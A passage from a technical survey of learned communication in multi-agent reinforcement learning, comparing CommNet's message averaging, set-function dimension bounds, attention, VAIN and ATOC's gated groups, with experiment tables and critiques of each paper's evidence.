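A fourth agent adds a row and a column and changes $C/2$ to $C/3$, but adds no weights. With hidden states of 50 numbers, the size used at the junction, $H$ and $C$ together have $2 \times 50^2 = 5{,}000$ weights for a team of any size. An unrestricted matrix for ten agents would have $500^2 = 250{,}000$ weights and work only for ten agents.

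The order of the agents doesn't matter either. If two agents swap places in the list, their outputs swap places too and nothing else changes, a property called permutation equivariance. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proved that a layer of this kind has the property only if all its diagonal blocks are equal and all its other blocks are equal, and it cites CommNet as a special case. A designer who wants interchangeable agents and fixed weights therefore has to weight all the other agents equally. Unequal weights have to be computed from the agents' observations or messages, as attention does.

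Sukhbaatar and colleagues also describe three variants:

- With local connectivity, an agent averages only the hidden states of agents within a certain range, so the set of senders changes as agents move.
- With skip connections, every module also receives the first encoding $h_j^0$, so an agent's own observation doesn't fade over several rounds.
- With temporal recurrence, the rounds are spread over time. The same module runs once per time step, and the agent acts at every step. The module can be a plain recurrent network (RNN) or an LSTM.

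### The lever game

The simplest test has five levers and a pool of 500 agents. In each round, the game draws five agents at random and shows each one only its own identity number. All five pull a lever at the same moment, and the reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled. If the agents knew each other's numbers, each could pull the lever that matches its rank among the five.

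With messages, agents trained by reinforcement learning pulled 94% of the levers on average, and agents trained directly on the sorted solution pulled 99%. Without messages, agents pulled 59% under both kinds of training. The hidden states of the communicating agents trained on the sorted solution varied smoothly with their identity numbers, which suggests that the agents were communicating these numbers.

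This baseline is weak. If five agents choose at random, the chance that nobody pulls a given lever is $0.8^5$, so on average they pull $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$ of the levers. The trained agents without messages pulled fewer, which means they favoured some levers over others. A fair estimate of the gain from messages under reinforcement learning is therefore about 27 percentage points rather than 35, which is still large.

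### The traffic junction

The junction experiment compared CommNet with three other models. In the first, agents did not communicate. In the second, they sent discrete symbols, and each agent could tell which symbols the others had sent but not how many agents had sent each one. The third was a single fully connected network that controlled all the cars, with no restriction on its weights. The table gives the percentage of medium-level episodes with at least one collision, with the original 3×3 field of view. The figures are means and standard deviations over five training runs.

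| | No memory | RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 9.4 ± 5.6 |
| Discrete messages | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 8.4 ± 3.4 |
| Fully connected | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 34.8 ± 19.7 | 4.8 ± 2.4 |
| CommNet | 2.2 ± 0.6 | 7.6 ± 1.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |

CommNet had the fewest failures with every type of module. Memory also helps a lot, since cars with an LSTM and no messages failed almost as rarely as CommNet cars with a plain RNN. The fully connected network could have learned CommNet's matrix but still failed more often, so CommNet's advantage over it must come from easier learning and not from greater capacity.

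Messages mattered more when the cars' vision was more limited. CommNet cars with no vision still avoided collisions in about 90% of episodes.

On the easy level, the failure rate was 0.3% with CommNet, 1.1% with discrete messages and 15.8% with no messages. The results on the hard level are much less convincing. CommNet failed in 22.5 ± 6.1% of episodes and agents without messages in 26.9 ± 6.0%, a difference smaller than either spread. Limiting messages to nearby cars gave a failure rate of 21.1 ± 3.4%, while discrete messages gave 28.2 ± 5.7%, no better than having no messages. The paper reports hard-level results only for the plain RNN, which was CommNet's weakest module on the medium level, so the poor results could be due to either the averaging or the module.

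### Combat and question answering

In the combat task, five agents fight five scripted bots on a 15×15 grid. Each fighter dies after three hits and has to wait one step after an attack. An agent sees only the 3×3 block around it, whereas an enemy that one bot sees is visible to all the bots. The table gives the percentage of battles won. A battle undecided after 40 steps counts as a draw.

| | No memory | RNN | LSTM |
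|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 34.2 ± 1.3 | 37.3 ± 4.6 | 44.3 ± 0.4 |
| Discrete messages | 29.1 ± 6.7 | 33.4 ± 9.4 | 46.4 ± 0.7 |
| Fully connected | 17.7 ± 7.1 | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 19.6 ± 4.2 |
| CommNet | 44.5 ± 13.4 | 44.4 ± 11.9 | 49.5 ± 12.6 |

CommNet again has the best average in each column, but its results varied widely from run to run. With the LSTM, its 5-point lead over agents without messages is well within that variation. The clearest gain came when the agents saw a 5×5 block and CommNet won 73.0 ± 0.7% of battles, while agents without messages won 60.5 ± 2.1%. CommNet also led with three fighters a side (51.0% against 29.2%) and with ten (45.4% against 30.5%), though the spreads were wide.

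Sukhbaatar and colleagues also applied CommNet to bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories. They gave each sentence its own agent, and letting the agents exchange messages cut the average error from 15.2% to 7.1%.

### What the cars' messages meant

To find out what the cars were sending, the researchers recorded $C h_j$ for each car and plotted these vectors in two dimensions. $C h_j$ is the sender's hidden state multiplied by the weights that receivers apply to incoming messages, so it leaves out anything in the hidden state that has no effect on the receivers.

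Most of the message vectors were close to zero, so the cars were effectively silent most of the time, even though the hidden states that produced the vectors varied widely. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that the shared channel may have caused this, since messages are hard to tell apart when every car sends one at once.

The remaining vectors formed clusters. The researchers examined three of them by running the junction with only two cars and recording messages and positions whenever one car braked. Cars sent messages in two of the clusters from one location each, and messages in the third from either of two locations. Messages in all three clusters coincided with the other car braking where it could avoid a collision. On each of the four approaches to the junction, messages were strongest at one square. Cars coming from the left never gave way, so the group seems to have combined a fixed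 priority rule with warnings about position.

This reading is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation from a simplified scene, and a car might have braked at those places anyway. The researchers did not run a stronger test, which would be to replace a message and check whether the other car still brakes.

### What an average hides

Many later designs start from an objection to averaging. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, argues that a message's importance depends heavily on the receiver's situation, while an average treats all senders alike. One worry is that averaging destroys information, and a separate worry is that it dilutes the one message that matters.

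Different sets of messages can have the same average. Suppose three agents have the hidden states 1, 4 and 7. Agent 1 receives $(4+7)/2 = 5.5$. With hidden states 1, 5 and 6, it also receives 5.5, so it has to respond in the same way in both cases. If the other agents' states were distances to approaching cars, agent 1 could not tell whether the nearest car was 4 or 5 squares away.

However, the loss depends on what the agents send. If they send the squares of their numbers, agent 1 receives $(16+49)/2 = 32.5$ in the first case and $(25+36)/2 = 30.5$ in the second. If they send both the number and its square, agent 1 can recover the two original numbers exactly. In the first case, the numbers add up to $2 \times 5.5 = 11$ and their squares add up to $2 \times 32.5 = 65$, so the product of the numbers is $(11^2 - 65)/2 = 28$. Only 4 and 7 have the sum 11 and the product 28. CommNet's encoder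 can learn approximate codes of this kind without a change to the architecture.

Averaging still loses the number of senders, however the agents encode their messages. The average is the same whether one agent sends 4 or two agents each send 4, whereas the sum would differ. This doesn't matter for a team of fixed size, because the average is the sum divided by a constant, but the number of cars at the junction varies.

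The same division causes the second problem. Suppose one car sends a warning of strength 10 and all the others send zero. With three cars at the junction, the warning reaches a receiver at strength 5. With twenty, it arrives at $10/19 \approx 0.53$. The silent cars add nothing to the sum, but they still count in the denominator. A receiver can learn to amplify weak signals, but it can't easily tell a faint warning in light traffic from a strong one in heavy traffic.

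### How many numbers the channel needs

If the receiver could reconstruct every message from the average, it could then pick out the relevant one. Mathematicians have studied how large messages must be to be recoverable from their sum, and their results also apply to averages when the number of senders is fixed.

Zaheer and colleagues considered functions of a set, meaning functions whose result doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. They proved that if the possible elements can be listed as first, second, third and so on, every such function has the form

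$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big).$$

In CommNet's terms, $\phi$ is the sender's network and $\rho$ is the receiver's. A single number is enough for the sum. For instance, $\phi$ can map the $k$-th possible element to $4^{-k}$. A set containing the first and third elements gives $4^{-1} + 4^{-3}$, which is 0.101 in base 4, and the digits show which elements are present. Zaheer and colleagues conjectured that the formula also holds for sets of real numbers of any size.

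Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, showed that this is misleading for neural networks, which compute continuous functions. Packing everything into one number generally requires a $\phi$ that is discontinuous everywhere. With continuous functions, the sum must contain at least $n$ numbers for the network to represent every continuous function of a set of $n$ real numbers, and $n$ are enough.

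Their proof uses the maximum. Suppose the sum always determines the largest number in a set. Then two sets with the same sum must have the same largest number. Removing that number from both leaves equal sums, so the next largest numbers must match too, and so on until the two sets are shown to be identical. The sum would therefore have to be different for every set, but no continuous function can fit $n$ independent numbers into fewer than $n$ without giving some sets the same value. So the limit applies even to a simple task like finding the exact distance to the nearest car. Approximating the maximum takes fewer numbers. If every sender transmits $e^{\beta x}$ with a large $\beta$, the logarithm of the sum, divided by $\beta$, is close to the largest $x$. But the same group showed in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) that a network still needs $n$ numbers if it must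 be able to approximate every continuous function of the set to any desired accuracy.

In practice, messages usually describe several quantities. Sved, Nambiar and Siegel (2026), in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling*, proved that for $n$ senders with $d$ real numbers each, the sum needs at least $d(n-1)$ numbers. An earlier result shows that $2nd+1$ are enough. If 19 cars each had three real numbers to report, the sum would need at least $3 \times 18 = 54$ numbers, and $2 \times 19 \times 3 + 1 = 115$ would be enough. The messages in the traffic experiments had 50 numbers. The bound gives an idea of how quickly the requirement grows, but it doesn't explain CommNet's weak result on the hard level, because it applies to real numbers, and positions and routes at the junction are discrete.

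These bounds apply to computing arbitrary functions, and a particular task may need far fewer dimensions. Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to find the median of a set. The error fell as they added dimensions to the summed vector, then levelled off, and the number of dimensions at which it levelled off grew roughly in line with the size of the set. That number was always below the bound for arbitrary functions, because the networks had learned to estimate the median for the kind of data they were trained on. A car that only has to decide whether to brake probably needs even fewer dimensions.

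A network built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is made up of linear pieces. If 4, 5, 6 and 7 all fall on the same piece, then $\phi(4) + \phi(7) = \phi(5) + \phi(6)$, so the sum again fails to distinguish {4, 7} from {5, 6}. Reshef and Dym (2025), in *On the (Non) Injectivity of Piecewise Linear Janossy Pooling*, proved that some confusion of this kind is unavoidable however large the network, and that summing over pairs of elements instead of single ones does not remove it. They also proved that the sum can distinguish all sets whose elements stay a minimum distance apart, as cars on separate squares of a grid do, though the required network size depends strongly on that distance.

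### Averaging against attention

An average can therefore carry a lot of information if the agents learn a suitable code. In *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023) tested whether agents do this. They trained CommNet agents with the usual average and compared them with agents that used attention, in which the receiver computes a weight for each incoming message and takes the weighted sum. The researchers expected averaging to lose information once the agents had enough to communicate.

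In their task, the environment picks two labels from a list and gives each agent one of them at random. Each agent sends one message of 16 numbers and then must state how many others have its label. A correct answer earns 1 point. The table gives the average score per agent over five runs. The constant-answer column shows the calculated score for an agent that always names the most likely number, assuming both labels are equally likely.

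| Agents | Labels | Constant answer | No messages | Average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.379 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.380 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.379 | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 0.941 ± 0.051 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.379 | 0.993 ± 0.008 | 0.847 ± 0.153 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.149 | 0.930 ± 0.137 | 0.858 ± 0.178 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.073 | 0.564 ± 0.092 | 0.492 ± 0.104 |
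| 24 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.065 | 0.381 ± 0.091 | 0.363 ± 0.046 |

Averaging never did worse than attention in Vanneste and colleagues' experiments, and with 24 labels it was both better on average and far more reliable. But the two methods tied in the easiest case, and with 8 or more agents the differences are smaller than the spreads, so their conclusion that averaging consistently outperformed attention is a little too strong. As in the lever game, the agents without messages are a poor baseline, because they scored well below what a constant answer would earn.

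To see how the agents coped with averaging, the researchers examined a small version with three agents, eight labels and messages of four numbers, of which the agents used only two. Plotted in a plane, the eight messages lie on a curve where one number grows roughly exponentially and the other roughly logarithmically. The average of two messages is the point halfway between them. If the messages were evenly spaced on a straight line, many pairs would share a midpoint, just as 4 and 7 have the same average as 5 and 6. The curve keeps the midpoints apart, much as squaring those numbers gives the two pairs different averages, 32.5 and 30.5.

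One pair of averages was still very close. In the researchers' numbering from 0 to 7, a message for label 6 and one for label 7 average to (2.05, 1.86), while two messages for label 0 average to (2.03, 1.91). An agent with label 6 has to answer "one" in the first case and "none" in the second. These agents consistently solved the task, so the small gap was apparently enough to tell the two cases apart.

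The study is good evidence that agents can learn encodings that work despite the averaging, but it is a weak test of the objection. Every message matters equally when the task is to count labels, so there is nothing to filter out. Averaging even suits the task, because if each label had its own position in the message, the average would give the share of agents with that label. The harder settings also do little to test the size of the channel. With three agents, a receiver has only two messages to tell apart. Two well-chosen numbers are enough for that, and it had 16.

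The lower scores for attention can't be due to a lack of capacity either, because attention with equal weights is an average. A more likely cause is that attention has three extra layers to train, and it learned more slowly throughout these experiments. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also notes that attention needs more computation. For a team of 20, attention needs a separate weight for each of the 380 pairs of sender and receiver, while CommNet can add up all the hidden states once and subtract each agent's own from the total.

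Attention outperforms averaging in some tasks where messages differ in relevance. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that MAGAT, an attention-based path planner for multiple agents, had much higher success rates under communication constraints than models that weight all messages equally. ATOC, which restricts communication to small groups of agents, outperformed CommNet in its designers' tests with large teams.

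Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, compared averaging with attention inside one system on three battles from the video game StarCraft II. Agents could exchange messages only with their neighbours, so information from further away took several rounds to reach them. In the battle between six agents and eight opponents, agents using attention won more often regardless of the number of rounds. In the other two battles, with teams of ten, averaging did about as well as attention with at least five rounds, but worse with only one.

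## VAIN: weighting senders by learned similarity

CommNet averages messages, so a warning from the one car that matters counts no more than a message from a car on the far side of the grid. A network could instead examine every pair of agents separately, but the number of pairs grows quickly as agents are added. The Vertex Attention Interaction Network (VAIN; Hoshen, 2017) is a compromise that runs its networks once per agent, then weights each message by the learned similarity between sender and receiver.

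### The pairwise alternative

Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, designed the pairwise approach to predict how physical objects move. For each receiver $i$ and sender $j$, a network $\psi$ takes the features of both objects and outputs a vector that describes the effect of $j$ on $i$. The model adds up these effects, and another network $\theta$ combines the sum with the receiver's own features $\phi(x_i)$:

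$$o_i = \theta\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} \psi(x_i, x_j),\; \phi(x_i)\Big).$$

CommNet has $\psi(x_j)$ in place of $\psi(x_i, x_j)$, so its messages can't depend on who receives them.

Modeling pairwise effects works very well in physics. For six bodies attracting each other by gravity, the interaction network predicted their next velocities with a mean squared error of 0.25, compared with 76 for the same model without interactions. The same trained network also worked with three or twelve bodies.

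However, $n$ objects require $n(n-1)$ runs of $\psi$, or 2,450 for 50 objects. Many of these runs contribute almost nothing. In a task with balls bouncing in a box, each ball collided on fewer than 1% of the steps. Battaglia and colleagues left skipping negligible interactions to future work.

### From features to a weighted sum

VAIN computes its output in five steps:

1. A first encoder turns each agent's features into a private encoding.
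2. A second encoder, also run once per agent, produces a message vector $m_i$ and an attention vector $a_i$. In Hoshen's experiments, the attention vector has ten numbers.
3. The weight of sender $j$ for receiver $i$ falls with the squared distance between their attention vectors:
$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\|a_i - a_j\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|a_i - a_k\|^2}}.$$
4. Each agent receives the weighted sum of the other agents' messages, $P_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, m_j$.
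5. A decoder combines $P_i$ with the agent's own encoding and produces the output.

The whole computation is differentiable, so the prediction error trains the attention vectors along with the rest of the model. Nobody has to specify which agents are relevant to each other.

In an example with three agents, the attention vectors are the single numbers 0, 0.5 and 2, and agents 2 and 3 send the messages 4 and 7. For agent 1, the exponentials are $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.779$ and $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$. Normalising over the two senders gives weights of 0.977 and 0.023, so agent 1 receives $0.977 \times 4 + 0.023 \times 7 \approx 4.07$, compared with a plain average of 5.5.

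Hoshen's formula differs slightly from this example because it normalises over all agents, including the receiver, before setting the receiver's own weight to zero. An agent is at distance 0 from itself, so its own term is $e^0 = 1$, the largest possible. Including this term reduces the other two weights to 0.433 and 0.010, and agent 1 receives about 1.80.

This may be an advantage. If no other agent is similar to the receiver, the weights in Hoshen's version all fall towards zero, whereas weights normalised over the senders would still add up to 1 and let irrelevant messages through at full strength. The total weight in Hoshen's version also rises with the number of similar senders, from 1/2 for one identical sender to 2/3 for two, so the channel keeps some information about how many there are, which a plain average loses.

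### What it costs

Hoshen describes VAIN as scaling linearly with the number of agents. The message encoder does run only once per agent, so 50 agents need 50 runs instead of 2,450. But VAIN still needs a weight for every pair of agents, and computing those weights grows quadratically.

The quadratic part takes little computation per pair, though. In the soccer experiment described below, one run of the message encoder takes roughly 100,000 multiplications, while each pair takes about 140, of which 10 are for the distance and 128 for scaling the message. At these sizes, the pairwise part takes more computation than the encoder once there are around 700 agents. Hoshen suggests keeping only the nearest neighbours in attention space when there are more than 1,000 agents, and using CommNet if even that takes too much computation.

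### Chess pieces, soccer players and bouncing balls

Hoshen tested VAIN on three prediction tasks. In the chess task, the model receives the type and square of every piece and predicts which piece will move next. In the soccer task, it predicts each player's position over the next four seconds from a single snapshot of positions, directions and speeds. In the third task, 50 identical balls bounce inside a square, and the model predicts how each ball's position and velocity will change in the next time step. The table compares VAIN with the alternatives, including a baseline that treats each agent on its own.

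| Task | Measure | No interaction | CommNet | Interaction network | VAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | accuracy (higher is better) | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.301 |
| Soccer | mean error in metres | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Balls | root-mean-square error | 0.547 | 0.510 | 0.139 | 0.135 |

VAIN has the best figure in every row, but the margins vary widely. Its error on the balls is about a quarter of CommNet's, while in soccer their figures differ by a centimetre. VAIN's lead over the interaction network is small throughout. In chess, the interaction network took about eight times as much computation as VAIN, even with a smaller encoder. For the balls, Hoshen gave the two models similar computing budgets, and VAIN's lead was greatest when the budget was small.

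The chess scores are low in absolute terms. One reason may be that the model also had to guess which side would move, since the listed inputs do not include whose turn it is. For comparison, *Otter* (2026) reports a model that predicts the exact move in 55.2% of positions, though on different games. Hoshen expected deep convolutional networks to do better than VAIN at this task and used chess only to compare ways of combining information from many agents.

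Hoshen also doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. In the published NIPS 2017 reviews of the submitted version, one reviewer asked whether the figures came from single runs, because some of the soccer differences were so small. Without an answer, it is hard to draw conclusions from the soccer result. The lead over CommNet on the balls task is too large for this to matter much.

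### When a few interactions matter

A ball's motion depends on the one ball it is about to hit, not on the other 48. Equal weights give that one ball only $1/49$, or about 2%, of the total weight. A suitable encoding could in principle make up for this, but CommNet predicted motion little better than assuming constant velocity did.

Hoshen plotted the weights for a few chosen balls. In one scene, the two nearest balls had high weights and the others had weights near zero. In another, a ball on a collision course had a much higher weight than a closer ball that was going to miss. The attention vectors must therefore reflect more than position, even though each depends on only one ball's features.

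The attention vector could do this by encoding where the ball will be a moment later. Suppose ball 1 is at 0 m and moving right at 3 m/s, ball 2 is at 3 m and moving left at the same speed, and ball 3 is at −1 m and also moving left at that speed. Half a second later, ignoring collisions, they would be at 1.5, 1.5 and −2.5 m. If these positions are the attention vectors, ball 1's unnormalised weight is $e^0 = 1$ for ball 2 and $e^{-16}$, practically zero, for ball 3, although ball 3 is closer now.

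For this task Hoshen left out the normalisation and summed the weighted messages, because physical forces are additive. The clearest result in the paper therefore supports weighting by learned distance, but not the normalised formula that VAIN uses elsewhere.

Soccer is different because many players each matter a little. The plotted weights were highest for the nearest players but roughly equal for the rest of the outfield, and only the goalkeeper, who was far away, usually got no weight. Hoshen calls this a mean-field pattern, unlike the sparse pattern for the balls. When the best weights are nearly equal, a plain average works nearly as well. Only the home team wore sensors, so the model had no data on the opponents, who may well be the most relevant agents for predicting a player's next move.

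The weights VAIN learned for chess were hard to interpret, though they tended to favour nearby and important pieces. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says VAIN suits settings where each agent interacts with few others.

### What a single weight cannot express

VAIN can scale a message up or down for each receiver, but it can't change the content. This matters when many interactions are strong and each depends on the pair in a complicated way. Under gravity, for example, the direction in which one body pulls another depends on both their positions. Hoshen says interaction networks should do better in this case.

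In *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018) found a similar weakness when they predicted the actions of trained agents in simple games. Their model computes a vector for each pair, like an interaction network, and also has a memory. It consistently made accurate predictions for longer than VAIN, although all the models scored similarly on an easy navigation game. In Stag Hunt, where agents collect apples alone or catch stags together, the pairwise model beat VAIN even without its memory. Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that a single attention weight is too limited for that game. However, their formula for VAIN multiplies the receiver's own features by the total weight, instead of weighting the senders' messages. If they implemented the formula as printed, they tested a weaker model than Hoshen's.

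Another limitation is that similarity is symmetric, since $\|a_i - a_j\|$ equals $\|a_j - a_i\|$, but relevance often isn't. At a junction, the car that must give way needs to know about the car with priority, which can drive on regardless. *SGCN* (Shi, Wang et al., 2021) gives the example of two pedestrians walking towards each other, where one steps aside and the other walks straight on. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) makes the same point about language models. If both sides of a comparison use the same learned vectors, their dot product is symmetric and can't express direction.

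Normalisation loosens this constraint a little. In the three-agent example, with weights normalised over the senders, agent 3 gives agent 2 a weight of 0.85, while agent 2 gives agent 3 only 0.12 because agent 1 is closer. This difference depends on the third agent, since two cars on their own must give each other the same weight. A car that no other car needs to know about could send a message close to zero, but this fails if even one car does need to know about it, because every receiver gets the same message before weighting.

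The usual solution is to give each agent two vectors, one for sending and one for receiving, as TarMAC does. Shi and colleagues do this for pedestrians, and their model predicted paths more accurately than earlier models. They never compared it with a symmetric version, so we can't tell from their tests how much of the gain came from direction. Making the links sparse by removing the weaker ones reduced the average error from 0.45 to 0.37.

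### Prediction is not communication for reward

Hoshen trained VAIN entirely by supervised learning, with correct answers taken from recorded games or a physics simulator. The chess pieces, players and balls were "agents" only in the sense that the model predicted their behaviour, and none chose an action or a message to earn a reward. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless presents VAIN as an extension of CommNet, and Das and colleagues include it in their comparison of communication methods, though they mark it as supervised.

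Hoshen's experiments therefore don't show that VAIN would learn useful weights from a noisy reward while the other agents keep changing, or that agents with better predictions would act better.

Tacchetti and colleagues provide some evidence on the second point. They placed a predictor inside a reinforcement-learning agent and paired the agent with trained partners. In Stag Hunt, this agent reached a score of 25 after about 600,000 steps, while an agent without the predictor took about a million. However, the predictor was not VAIN, and the agents had no communication channel.

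Some evidence also suggests that reward can train attention weights. *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses attention in the critics that estimate each agent's future reward. In a cooperative navigation task, learned weights and equal weights gave almost the same average reward (−1.74 and −1.76), and equal weights were also competitive in a treasure-collecting task. Equal weights did poorly in a third task, in which four rovers that couldn't see their surroundings each depended on guidance from one of four towers, with new random pairs in every episode. There, the critic learned to give a high weight to the rover's own tower without being given the pairings. This fits the contrast between the balls and the soccer players, but these weights only helped to estimate rewards during training and didn't affect which messages reached the rovers.

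## Deciding when to communicate: ATOC and IC3Net

A low attention weight reduces the effect of an irrelevant message, but the sender still transmits it and the receiver still computes its weight. An agent can avoid sending such messages by using a gate, which is a learned yes-or-no decision about whether to communicate at a given moment. ATOC and IC3Net, both from 2018, use gates in quite different ways.

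### The argument from message overload

Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, designed ATOC around the claim that most messages in a large team are of little use to the agents receiving them. Suppose 50 agents are each looking for a free landmark. An agent can learn something useful from a neighbour heading for the same landmark, but little or nothing from the other 48. Jiang and Lu argue that an agent receiving all 49 messages can't pick out the useful one, so communication barely helps and may make cooperation harder to learn. Sending every message to every agent also takes bandwidth, time and computation.

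In principle, a network can learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. Only experiments can show whether agents manage to do so when the reward is noisy. A fixed communication structure would also reduce the noise, but Jiang and Lu object that it rules out some useful exchanges. In ATOC, agents form small temporary groups instead.

### How ATOC forms groups

The name is short for "attentional communication", which is a little misleading. ATOC's attention unit does not weight messages. It is a small network that outputs a single probability, which determines whether an agent starts a group. The idea comes from vision models that choose which part of an image to examine next. The full procedure has five steps:

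1. The first layers of agent $i$'s policy network turn its observation into a hidden state $h_i$ of 128 numbers. Jiang and Lu call this the agent's thought, because it encodes both what the agent observes and what it is inclined to do.
2. Every $T = 15$ time steps, the attention unit takes $h_i$ as input and determines whether the agent becomes an initiator.
3. An initiator chooses up to $m$ collaborators from the agents it can observe. It prefers agents that no group has selected yet, then agents in other groups, then other initiators, and takes the nearest first within each category. The group stays together for 15 steps.
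4. At each step, the channel takes the thoughts of all group members and returns an integrated thought $\tilde{h}_i$ to each of them.
5. The remaining layers compute the action from $h_i$ and $\tilde{h}_i$, or from $h_i$ alone if the agent is in no group.

The gate only controls whether an agent starts an exchange. A nearby initiator can still select an agent whose gate is closed and receive its thought.

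An agent can also belong to several groups, which lets information spread beyond one neighbourhood. If agent $k$ is in the groups of both $p$ and $q$, the channel first runs on $p$'s group. It then runs on $q$'s group using $k$'s updated thought, so $q$ indirectly receives information about agents it may not be able to observe.

### BiCNet and the order of the agents

ATOC's channel is a bidirectional LSTM that runs along a row of agents instead of the usual sequence of time steps. One pass carries a hidden state from the first agent to the last, and another carries one from the last to the first. Each agent's output combines both passes, so it can depend on every member of the group.

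*Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (Peng, Wen and colleagues, 2017) had already used this kind of channel in BiCNet to connect the whole team. BiCNet has the same number of weights for a team of any size, as CommNet does, but unlike CommNet it treats agents differently depending on their place in the order. Peng and colleagues keep the order fixed because it can break ties between equally good joint plans. For example, two cars that reach a junction together need some way to settle which one goes first.

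BiCNet was also tested on a simple game in which each agent observes a random number and must output the sum of all the agents' numbers. With three agents, the value passed from the second to the third rose with the sum of the first two numbers, much like a running total. BiCNet's average error was 0.97 with ten agents and 3.12 with twenty, compared with 1.18 and 3.88 for CommNet.

BiCNet won more often than CommNet in three of five StarCraft battles, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. Each win rate comes from 100 test games, so leads of 71% to 68% and 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was with ten marines against thirteen zerglings, where BiCNet won 64% of games and CommNet won 44%. BiCNet's agents received a shared observation in addition to their local views, so these battles test coordination more than communicating information that other agents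 lack.

In a row of 50 agents, information from one end must pass through 48 intermediate updates to reach the other and can be lost along the way. ATOC keeps the rows short by running the channel within each group. Jiang and Lu also expect the LSTM's gates to keep useful information and discard the rest.

### Where the gate's label comes from

Jiang and Lu train ATOC with DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. The critic's gradient flows back through the action into the policy network and the channel, so the messages get a direct training signal, as in DIAL. The gate's yes-or-no decision blocks this gradient, so the gate needs a separate training target.

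The critic provides one by estimating what the exchange was worth. For an initiator $i$ with group $G_i$, the gain is

$$\Delta Q_i = \frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{j \in G_i}\big[Q(o_j, a_j) - Q(o_j, \bar{a}_j)\big],$$

where $a_j$ is the action agent $j$ took after communicating and $\bar{a}_j$ is the action the same policy network would have chosen from $h_j$ alone. Because the gain is an average over the group, an agent can get credit for starting an exchange that mainly helps others.

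At the end of each episode, the training program rescales the gains to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta\hat{Q}_i = \frac{\Delta Q_i - \min \Delta Q}{\max \Delta Q - \min \Delta Q}.$$

Gains of −1, 1 and 3 become labels of 0, 0.5 and 1. The attention unit then learns to predict the label from the initiator's thought by minimising the log loss

$$-\Delta\hat{Q}_i \log p_i - (1-\Delta\hat{Q}_i)\log(1-p_i),$$

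which is lowest when its output $p_i$ equals the label.

The rescaling loses the difference between helpful and harmful communication because the labels only rank the exchanges within one episode. Gains of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the smallest gain is labelled 0 although communicating helped. Gains of −3, −2 and −1 get the same labels, so the last is labelled 1 although communicating did harm. A single extreme value can also distort the labels, since gains of 0, 1, 2 and 100 become 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1.

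This may make the gate unlikely to end up always open or always closed, because nearly every episode contains both a 0 and a 1. However, the algorithm records gains only for groups that formed, so the gate gets no direct evidence about the exchanges it prevented.

### Fifty agents and fifty landmarks

In the main experiment, 50 agents have to spread out over 50 landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes only the three nearest agents and four landmarks. Its reward at each step is $-d$, where $d$ is the distance to its nearest landmark, with a penalty of 1 for a collision. Jiang and Lu compared ATOC with CommNet, BiCNet and a version without communication. They also switched off the messages of trained ATOC agents without retraining them. Finally, they tested the trained agents in a world with 100 agents and 100 landmarks. The table gives averages over 30 test games.

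| | ATOC | ATOC, messages off | No communication | CommNet | BiCNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents: landmarks occupied | 92% | 40% | 22% | 12% | 16% |
| 50 agents: collisions | 13 | 47 | 32 | 59 | 51 |
| 50 agents: mean reward | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.52 |
| 100 agents: landmarks occupied | 89% | not given | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| 100 agents: collisions | 28 | not given | 53 | 68 | 91 |

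CommNet and BiCNet did worse than agents with no channel, as expected from the overload argument. Their agents tended to hang back and gather around landmarks, while the agents without communication often rushed for the same one. ATOC agents turned to another landmark when a neighbour was likely to get there first. They communicated mostly in crowded areas with free landmarks, and less as more landmarks were occupied.

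But the experiment doesn't show that the gate was responsible. ATOC differs from CommNet in its gate, its local groups and its LSTM channel, and Jiang and Lu did not test these separately. CommNet with local connectivity, where each agent averages only its neighbours' messages, would have been a natural comparison. Local connectivity might have removed most of the irrelevant messages without a gate.

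Switching off ATOC's messages reduced the share of occupied landmarks from 92% to 40%. Agents that never had a channel occupied 22%, but they collided less and earned a higher reward than the ATOC agents without messages. The ATOC agents had evidently come to rely on messages to avoid each other.

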